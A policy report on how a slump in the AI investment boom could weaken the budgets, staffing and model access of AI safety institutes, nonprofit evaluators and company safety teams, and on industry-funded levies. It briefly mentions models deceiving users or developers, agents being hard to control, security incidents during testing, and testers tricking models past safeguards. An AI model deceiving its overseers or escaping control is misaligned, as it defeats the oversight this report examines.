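# What happens to AI safety funding and oversight if a state-backed AI boom stalls

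## The AI boom, the state's part in it, and what a stall would be

AI safety is the effort to find out whether artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, and to keep them from doing so. Much of this work is testing. Specialists in government, companies and nonprofits probe new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and check that the models' safeguards work. Taxpayers fund some of these specialists, AI companies fund others, and much of the remaining money comes from donors whose wealth is largely in technology shares.

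This testing has grown during an investment boom in which governments promote and finance the AI industry while also overseeing it. Nobody knows whether the boom will end in a slump, but it is worth asking early how one would affect the testing, because legislatures usually set budgets a year at a time and new funding laws take longer.

### The size of the boom

Most of the boom's money goes into data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Four American companies, often called hyperscalers, dominate the spending: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier. That is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. They plan to spend nearly three times that in 2026,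 $720–740 billion. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so they somewhat overstate spending on AI. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California and a critic of how companies are financing the boom, puts the whole industry's spending for the year at nearly $1 trillion in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026).

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of profits, but now they also borrow. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026) reported the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bonds from the hyperscalers will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators added, the sector is borrowing more than the British government. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4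 trillion.

A good part of the worry is about "off-balance-sheet" borrowing, which does not appear as debt in a technology company's own accounts. The technology company and its financial partners set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, which borrows money to build a data centre and owns it. The technology company reassures lenders by signing a lease or purchase agreement, and may also guarantee some of the debt. Meta secured $30 billion through an arrangement of this general type in late 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Some deals are also circular. In a 2025 example from the same article, the chipmaker Nvidia was investing $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. Money that Nvidia invests can return as sales, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how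 much of the demand is independent.

The Bank of England (2026), in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. The Bank did not forecast a crash, and it credited AI investment with supporting global growth. But an economy that depends on this spending has more to lose when it drops.

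Nvidia's shares fell 13% when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and the company lost about $800 billion in market value that week, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that by 20 November the shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, despite strong quarterly results. Companies in the Nasdaq composite, an index heavy with technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in one week.

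Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) then described AI shares as recovering on 1 December. Three days later, Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that they had fallen again. These swings took days or weeks, whereas data-centre plans run over years. But Fitzgerald's count of those plans dates from 30 October, before the worst of the selling, so it doesn't show whether companies have trimmed them since.

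### How states take part

In this report, a boom is state-backed when governments are also funders, guarantors, shareholders, customers or promoters of the industry. What the public stands to lose depends on the form of backing.

Research programmes are the most familiar form of state involvement. The US Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI in science, began in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion to AI in science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money comes from the budgets of existing agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, and the White House expects total federal science funding to fall in 2027. So a government can fund AI generously while cutting research overall, and a safety researcher on an ordinary federal grant may not benefit from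 the boom.

Public investment funds put state money into companies in the hope of a return. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund backs British AI firms. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor, was one of the first equity funders of Stargate, the American data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. A government can also hold equity without a dedicated fund, as the US does with its 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The US government also takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales.

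With a guarantee, the state pays nothing at first but promises to absorb losses later. The European Commission proposed something close to this in February 2025 with InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in which the EU budget would take on part of the risk for other investors. Guarantees look cheap in a boom, but the state has to pay out in a bust, when tax revenue is also falling.

Governments also buy from AI companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggested that AI companies would rely more on defence work if consumer and business markets disappointed. Governments can also make building easier. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) attacked the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs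 Act, a bill on construction permits, as a package of giveaways to the AI sector. It is an opinion piece by opponents, and supporters of faster permits would describe the bill differently, but it shows how a planning rule can work as a subsidy without government spending.

China funds AI through a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital. Chatham House judged that the country's AI sector is better protected from a financial shock because Chinese developers have favoured smaller, cheaper models and practical uses.

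### The dispute over stakes and bail-outs

In 2026, people in Washington debated whether the government should own part of the leading AI companies and whether it should rescue them if they fail.

The ownership idea became public in June, when President Donald Trump told reporters that his team would look into giving Americans a stake in AI companies, which he said "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (The Straits Times, *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake in AI*, 2026). One version was a Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) added that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, wanted to go further and that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was staying out. In July OpenAI reportedly offered Washington 5%. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing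 a stake in Anthropic. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs but said of buying shares, "I might" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Supporters of government stakes, on both left and right, argue that if AI produces enormous wealth, the public should own some of it. Trump pointed to the Intel stake and put the government's gain on it at about $60 billion. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, pressed the objection from the right that government stakes concentrate still more power in Washington.

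State ownership also creates a conflict of interest, which matters more for safety. A government that owns shares in an AI company loses money when its own testers find a reason to delay that company's product. The government might still let them delay it, and ownership could even give it better access to the company's models. But in the same October interview, Trump opposed AI regulation, saying it could put companies out of business.

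The argument over bail-outs sharpened with the November sell-off. Schiff wanted Congress to announce in advance that no AI company is too big to fail. He argued that investors who expect a rescue take bigger risks, which makes a crash more likely. He cited 2008, when Congress rescued the banks, and said the average American family lost a third of its wealth between 2007 and 2010. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to reject public rescue money in any circumstances. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a paper for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer wanted policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a bail-out.

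The main argument for a rescue is that the alternative may be worse for people who never bought an AI share. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), has warned that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Federal Reserve would probably put a lot of cash into the financial system if the bubble burst. He also expected such a rescue to favour the rich and add to the national debt.

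The main question is whether a government would keep a promise of no rescue in a real crisis. Schiff's account gives some reason for doubt. The officials who had called the mortgage trouble contained later begged Congress for a bail-out in 2008. A bail-out is also harder to distinguish from a government stake than the debate implies. If a government bought new shares in a struggling AI company during a slump, the company would be getting rescue money, though the government would call it an investment.

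### What would count as a stall

In this report, a stall is a fall in AI investment that lasts a year or more, whatever the cause. The sell-off of November 2026 was not a stall, because it lasted weeks and was a fall in share prices, not in what companies spend on building. It could still turn out to have been the start of one.

A stall could begin in the markets, with a credit or share-price shock. If lenders pull back or interest rates rise, companies that rely on borrowing have to stop projects even where customers are waiting. Xinhua reported that traders saw a nearly 90% chance of a rate increase at the Federal Reserve's December 2026 meeting. The Bank of England also noted that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks.

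Revenue could also fall short of expectations. Companies are building for sales they expect to make later, and the IMF has warned that poor results on earnings and productivity could set off an abrupt fall in technology shares. Evidence from late 2026 leans against this for now. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. But that growth could still be too little to justify spending $700 billion a year, and some cloud customers are AI companies spending their investors' money.

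Public opposition, limited electricity or late suppliers might stall construction. In polling that TIME put to Trump, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana would use twice as much electricity as the city of New Orleans. Delays have already had a small effect on spending, with Microsoft cutting its planned 2026 total by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A stall of this sort would leave demand for AI intact and probably raise the price of computing power for everyone, including safety testers.

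The last possibility is a deliberate slowdown, in which governments or companies hold back development because they judge the systems unsafe. Those safety concerns would make testing more important, so politicians would find it awkward to cut the testers' budgets, though they might not after a market crash. A stall can also have several causes at once, and the Bank of England's central concern was that several weaknesses would give way together.

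The boom could stall even if AI kept improving. AI capability was advancing fast in late 2026, although Chatham House had argued in December 2025 that language models were hitting a plateau and that this was one reason a bubble might burst. The Bank of England, which doesn't sell AI products, reported that capability had continued to grow since July, notably in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It added that recent incidents had illustrated how hard agents are to control. Falling investment does affect the technology over time, because less money means fewer chips for training the next models. But AI could easily become more capable during a year of falling investment, and the people who test it would have as much to do as before.

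### Evaluations and safety institutes

Those people's basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model could help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, for example, testers might build practice networks with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a human attacker would have, and record how far it gets without help. They may then repeat the exercise with a version of the model that refuses such requests, and try to persuade or trick it into helping. The first test measures the model's ability and the second measures its safeguard, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

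Good evaluations are hard to maintain. Testers need access to the model, preferably before its release, and enough computing power to run it many times. They also need staff whose skills AI companies pay very well for. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test no longer distinguishes a capable model from a dangerous one, and someone has to write harder tasks.

A safety institute is a public body that does this work for a government. Britain founded the first in 2023, as a research organisation rather than a regulator, and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Nonprofit groups and the AI companies' own safety teams also run evaluations. In the following sections, safety capacity means staff, money, computing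 power, legal powers and access to models. An institute can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, a budget cut might leave it with all its legal powers but no staff to run the tests.

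## Who pays for AI safety work, and how a stall would reach each budget

Government testing of AI costs very little. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, together run on roughly $98 million a year, which the four hyperscalers spend on capital projects in a little over an hour. Governments could afford to keep paying for the testing through almost any slump, though they might choose not to. Nonprofit evaluators and company safety teams have other sources of funding, so a stall would affect their budgets differently.

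| Body | Who pays | Money | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | British taxpayers | £66 million a year, plus an extra £120 million from October 2026 | Companies agree to it |
| CAISSI (US) | US taxpayers | About $10 million for 2026 | Companies agree to it |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Part of the European Commission's spending | The Commission can demand it by law |
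| Canada's institute | Canadian taxpayers | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Companies agree to it |
| METR | Donors | Grants | Companies agree to it |
| Apollo Research | Donors and commercial clients | Grants and contracts | Companies agree to it |
| Company safety teams | Customers and investors | No separate public figure | They work inside the company |

### Britain's institute and the October package

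The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave the government's total backing as £360 million, or about five and a half years of spending at the current rate. The highest salary below the senior leadership is £145,000, and many staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there.

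The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, so ministers could shrink it or merge it with something else without a new law. They have been expanding it instead. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) listed an extra £120 million for AISI in a package of about £600 million. The list gives no period for the spending, so the new money can't simply be added to AISI's annual budget. It would raise that budget by about 60%, to £106 million a year, if spread over three years, or by about 36% if spread over five.

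Most of the package is for defence against threats. A new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, gets £100 million. Another £65 million will pay for countermeasures against pathogens, and £130 million will go to cyber defence. But about £180 million, or 30% of the package, is mainly for promoting AI or putting it to use. It is made up of £60 million for a fund that will invest in British companies using AI in robotics and manufacturing, £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, and smaller sums for a chip design academy, a prize for AI solutions to policy problems and local AI projects.

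Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced the package days before its budget of 28 October, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. AISI's increase therefore came while the government was worried about AI and still investing in it.

### How the American centre lost capacity in a boom

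CAISI had a much worse two years, but not because of a stall. It began under President Joe Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2025 it lost staff, including its first director, Elizabeth Kelly. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, a change that Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved away from safety. The Trump administration also issued an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review but does not require testing.

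According to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the government then hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to an official, the appointment had always been interim and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By 8 November it had not named one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running both NIST and CAISI.

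The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders can't check unpublished work or easily tell whether a budget cut has damaged it. A testing centre that doesn't publish can still be useful to the government, and AISI also keeps much of its research private.

Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the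 Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money.

The centre could use the money, since its allocation is about an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI, by ABC News' comparison. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a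 proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the argument over it to delay the bill.

Even if the bill passes, it will only authorise spending up to a certain level, and Congress will still have to provide the money in a separate appropriation. The administration's request for 2027 is higher than the bill's figure. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the request would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million, slightly more than the usual $10 million figure, to $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

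Almost everyone with a say in CAISI's funding wants it to have more. Kratsios told lawmakers it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and OpenAI has lobbied for extra funding. In early December 2026, a budget dispute over other issues was still holding up the increase. Congress had passed a stopgap funding bill in September, and stopgaps generally hold agencies near the previous year's spending. News From The States' *US House clears spending stopgap backed by Trump that averts government shutdown* (2026) attributed the bill's passage partly to a wish to avoid another shutdown like the previous year's, when a dispute over health-insurance tax credits closed the government for 43 days. The stopgap expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described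 the 2027 funding levels as unsettled. If an agency this small and widely supported can't get an increase promptly during a boom, it would be unwise to count on one in a slump.

### Other institutes, independent evaluators and company teams

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which both supervises AI companies and promotes the industry. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their providers. The money comes from the EU budget, whose broad limits governments fix for seven years at a time, and the current period ends in 2027.

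Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up institutes, according to The New York Times. Canada's started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year if spread evenly. That is modest, but a five-year commitment protects an institute from one bad budget, unlike CAISSI's annual appropriation.

Among the best-known evaluators outside government are METR, an American nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users or developers. METR relies on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo has combined grants with commercial work. A slump could affect the two differently, because donors and customers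 may cut back for different reasons.

Company safety teams, such as those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the best access to models because they work on them before anyone outside sees them. None of the three companies publishes a budget that would let outsiders compare their safety spending. Safety spending would be hard to separate out anyway, because an engineer who stops a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions is usually both doing safety work and improving the product. Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion last year, according to Reuters, which is over a hundred times the annual budget of Britain's AISI, so the company would outspend AISI if even 1% of that went on safety.

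### Fees, taxes and donations

A stall could reach these budgets through six channels, and in three of them the payer simply has less money.

A stall would most directly reach budgets funded by fees. If a regulator charges AI companies a share of their revenue, its income falls when their revenue falls. If it charges for each model it reviews, its income falls when companies release fewer models, even if each one takes just as long to test. The regulator can raise its rates, but a stall is when companies are least able to pay more and most inclined to complain.

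This channel barely affects the public institutes at present, because taxpayers fund them. That could change in the United States. In October 2026 the White House launched a task force to carry out its Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that industry leaders may get permission to set up their own body for safety and security standards. It is unclear who would pay for it, but industries usually fund such bodies through membership fees. If this one took over testing that CAISSI does now, American oversight would depend more on the industry's finances.

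A stall would have the same effect on companies' own safety teams, even though they don't depend on fees. When investors stop supplying cash, a company that spends more than it earns has to cut spending, and work that brings in no sales is an obvious candidate. Safety work that customers notice would probably survive, since a bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks its data. Long-range research and tests for dangers that no customer has asked about would be easier to drop. Companies would also have to decide how much computing power to leave to the safety team when they need every chip to bring in revenue.

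A stall would reach government budgets more slowly through tax receipts. During a boom, governments collect tax on company profits, employees' share awards and investors' gains. In a bust these receipts shrink, while unemployment and any guarantees the state has given start to cost more. The finance ministry then asks departments for savings, and each department decides what to protect. AISI's £66 million is about £1 in every £20,000 that the British government spends, so cutting it would barely help the public finances. AISI could still lose money if the ministry demanded the same percentage saving from every department.

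In its 2027 request for NIST, the administration proposed cutting the laboratories' funding by about 14% while raising CAISSI's to two and a half times its existing level, so cuts to the parent agency do not have to shrink the testing centre. CAISSI was protected because AI was one of the administration's priorities. If AI stopped being a priority after a crash, the centre would have to compete for money inside a smaller agency, without the protection it had in 2026.

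Budget calendars also delay the damage. Gates and Szakal reported in June 2026 that NIST was working on its request for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027, while Congress was still considering the previous year's budget. A market crash could therefore come after officials had drafted a request but before legislators voted on it. Multi-year settlements delay the damage further. AISI cites long-term funding commitments, Canada's initial money runs for five years, and the EU's next long-term budget starts in 2028. A short stall might end before it reached any of these bodies, but a long one could come while a government was deciding the next settlement, which might leave the institute with poor funding for years.

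Donations can fall faster. The donors behind nonprofit safety work hold many technology shares, so a fall in share prices soon reduces what they can give. A donor who gives away a fixed percentage of a fortune each year will give 30% less when the fortune falls by 30%. Grants already promised usually give the recipient some time, but an evaluator can't use a grant with six months left to hire a specialist for three years. However good its work, METR is more exposed to a fall in share prices than a government institute is.

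### Political attention and the state's own stake

The other channels can close even when there is plenty of money.

Political attention to AI safety depends partly on the boom and partly on the danger. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how quickly AI's abilities were advancing, as he recalled to The New York Times. Those abilities could keep advancing during a stall, and incidents like those that preceded the October package could continue. But the British government also justified that package on economic grounds, arguing that the country would get AI's benefits only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. A slump would make those benefits look smaller and give ministers more urgent things to talk about, such as jobs and pensions, so they would have to justify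 the budget on security grounds alone.

The effect on funding would come in stages. A minister stops mentioning AI risk in speeches, a vacant director's post stays vacant, and a planned increase slips to the following year. An institute can decline considerably in this way before anyone announces a cut. Some of this had already happened to CAISSI in 2026, although AI was constantly in the news. White House attention may even have been part of the problem, if critics are right that the administration wants closer control of what the centre reports.

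A state that owns part of an AI company may also weaken oversight to protect its investment. This conflict of interest gets worse when the company is short of cash and a delayed release would lose it revenue it badly needs. Without ordering anyone to change a test result, ministers could ask for another round of tests, keep the report private, or cut the testers' budget the next year and spend the money on something that helps the company.

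No public record shows a government doing this to AISI or CAISSI, but some conditions would make it easier. AISI's parent ministry is also responsible for promoting the British AI industry. In the United States, Gates and Szakal justify CAISSI's proposed funding increase partly by the testing it would do for cyber, chemical and biological threats. They also want the money to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen America's "technological and marketplace dominance". One of the listed tasks is to analyse leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities.

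This promotional motive helped to produce the largest increase anyone in the administration had formally requested for the centre. In a stall, a government anxious to sell American AI might decide that buyers want proof of safety, and CAISI's budget could hold up well as a result. But the same motive would favour tests that make American products look good or Chinese ones look bad, and an evaluator can lose its usefulness this way even if its budget isn't cut. Anyone checking whether safety capacity survived a slump would need to look at what the institutes tested and published as well as at their appropriations.

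### Help in kind

The last channel is the loss of in-kind support from companies, such as early access to models, free use of them, computing power and information about how they were built. This support rarely appears in budgets, but it would be expensive to replace, and some of it cannot be bought.

In-kind support can make up a large share of AI safety funding. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts government funding and company commitments for the lab at up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to £200 million. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies are offering credits and access to models, not cash. Up to two-thirds of the total is therefore support that the lab can't use to pay biologists or buy sequencing machines.

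A credit is a promise of free use of a model, up to a certain value at the company's prices. It probably costs the company less than its face value, so £200 million of credits is a smaller gift than £200 million in cash, though it may be worth the full amount to a lab that would otherwise have bought the service. How easily companies can honour credits in a stall depends on the cause. If customers disappear, the companies will have idle chips and can honour credits at little cost. If electricity or loans for new data centres are scarce, every free query will use capacity that a company could have sold. If a company goes bankrupt, the lab may have to wait with the other creditors. A company that promised "up to" an amount can also provide less without breaking its promise.

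If it lost its credits, the lab could switch to a cheaper model or one it can run itself. Evaluators have a harder problem because they need access to the particular model they are testing. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over fears that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside America that got to test the model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced it. Another country's institute would have needed Anthropic's agreement to do the same, however much public money it had.

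Even the AI Security Institute (AISI) has access only to what companies choose to share, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much that is. AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create their leading models. Both could be true if companies discuss their general approach but withhold the details.

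In autumn 2026 two companies went further and let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the research group Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

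Embedded assessors can see things that no outside test would reveal, such as how a company responds to an alarming result before release. But the host's staff have to answer questions, set up secure access and review drafts for trade secrets. A company that has just laid off a tenth of its workforce may have less time for this. It may also be warier of criticism while trying to raise money, or have new owners who dislike the arrangement. Since these agreements are voluntary, a company could narrow them when they come up for renewal. Doing so would hurt its reputation somewhat, which is probably the agreements' best protection, though a weaker one if everyone is focused on the share price.

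### How exposed each funder is

The ratings below are judgements based on the arrangements in place in December 2026. They estimate how much damage each channel could do to a body in a stall of two or three years, not how likely a stall is. "Fees" includes the income companies use to pay their own safety teams.

| Body | Fees | Tax receipts | Donor wealth | Political attention | State's own stake | Help in kind |
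|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | Medium | None | Medium | Medium | High |
| CAISSI | None at present | Medium | None | High | High | High |
| EU AI Office | None | Low until 2028 | None | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Canada's institute | None | Low until 2029 | None | Medium | Low | Medium |
| METR | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
| Apollo Research | Medium | Low | High | Low | Low | High |
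| Company safety teams | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low, unless the state buys shares | Low |

CAISI has the worst ratings of the public bodies because its budget is annual, it has no permanent director or statute, and the White House is considering taking shares in companies that CAISI tests. Its tax rating is only medium because the centre costs so little and the administration wants to expand it. A small change in political priorities could do it more harm than a deep recession. AISI rates better because it has a larger budget and longer commitments, but it depends just as heavily on companies to give it access.

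The EU AI Office is rated low for help in kind because the Commission has a legal right to demand access. The Commission would still need capable staff to use that right, and companies could make access slow and awkward. The Office's rating for the state's own stake reflects the Commission's plan to share private investors' risk through InvestAI, which would give the same institution a reason to want AI companies to succeed.

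METR and Apollo could face both of the risks rated high for them at once. A fall in AI shares would make donors poorer just as companies were looking for savings, and neither evaluator has a tax-funded budget to fall back on. Government institutes would probably have another year or so before lower tax receipts reduced their appropriations. If they wanted to hire people laid off by nonprofits and companies, that year would be the time to do it.

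## The case for tying safety budgets to the industry

AI companies' spending rose sharply in 2026, while CAISSI was still waiting for Congress to increase its funding. A levy on AI companies could have closed some of that gap automatically. If the levy takes a fixed share of what the industry earns or spends, funding for testing grows with the industry without a yearly vote. Funding also shrinks with the industry, but supporters can argue that a smaller industry should need less oversight.

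### Why the industry should pay

A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, while other people bear much of the risk. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and their usual remedy is to charge whoever causes it. The polluter-pays principle in environmental policy applies the same idea by making a factory pay to control its own waste. Applied to AI, the principle would make developers pay for the testing their products require.

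In theory the charge should equal the expected harm, which nobody can calculate for AI. A levy that covers only the cost of testing avoids this problem because that cost is known, and it is also tiny. A levy of 0.1% on the hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026 would raise about $730 million, more than seven times what AISI and CAISI spend together. Matching their current budgets would take about 1.3 cents per $100 of that capital spending. A charge of that size seems very unlikely to slow the industry down.

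The same numbers show that taxpayers pay very little for testing, so sparing them is a weak argument for a levy. The main advantage is political, because an agency with its own income doesn't have to compete with pensions for money in a recession, or wait for more while Congress argues about something else. But Congress would have to let the agency spend the levy without a separate appropriation, or the agency would still depend on a yearly vote.

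The amount of oversight needed depends partly on how active the industry is. Each new model needs new tests, so testers have less to do if companies release half as many models. But models already in use still need monitoring, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a stall cut the levy by half, the oversight work would probably fall by less than half.

It is also unclear which companies should pay most. *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax the data that companies use to train models and spend some of the proceeds on safety research. One reader objected in a comment that the first company to build a model of a given power adds much more risk than those that catch up later. They suggested charging only for models near or beyond the current frontier, in proportion to how far they exceed a threshold. That is closer to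 the polluter-pays principle than a tax on revenue is, but it needs a reliable measure of a model's power, which is much harder to audit than revenue.

### Levies, fees and taxes on offer

New York has gone furthest towards a safety levy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of the most advanced models. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) put the threshold for the law's obligations at $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must fund the office through "pro rata assessments", according to the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki,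 so each pays a share based on some measure of its size. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, and it now charges cryptocurrency firms too, as Haqshanas reported in *New York Financial Regulator Adopts Assessment Rule for Crypto Companies*.

Unlike a percentage of revenue, the total raised by a levy of this kind depends on what the office costs, so a fall in the industry's income doesn't automatically cut the office's budget. If some companies fall below the threshold, the rest each pay more. But the budget doesn't grow automatically in a boom either, because someone has to decide how big the office should be. New York's law therefore follows the polluter-pays principle but lacks the automatic growth that makes a levy attractive.

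The best-known national plan comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he called for an American standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Hassabis wrote that the funding should be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, to pay for top staff and large amounts of computing power, but he gave no rate or sum. The proposed body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that supervises American brokers. As SiliconANGLE explained, the firms that FINRA regulates pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

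The White House was reviewing a similar proposal within days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would prefer a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, like the one that regulates aviation. Companies could also fund that kind of agency, so choosing between a public regulator and an industry body doesn't settle who pays.

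Some proposals would make companies spend more on safety without sending the money through a regulator. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies normally pay for the audits they are required to have, so this would work much like a fee. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted taxpayers to share the cost through a 25% tax credit on AI security research and responsible development, which Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) described. To qualify, a company would have to publish its findings and spend more on such research than it did the year before. A company that cut its safety team during a stall would therefore get no credit,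 even though a subsidy might have saved some of those jobs.

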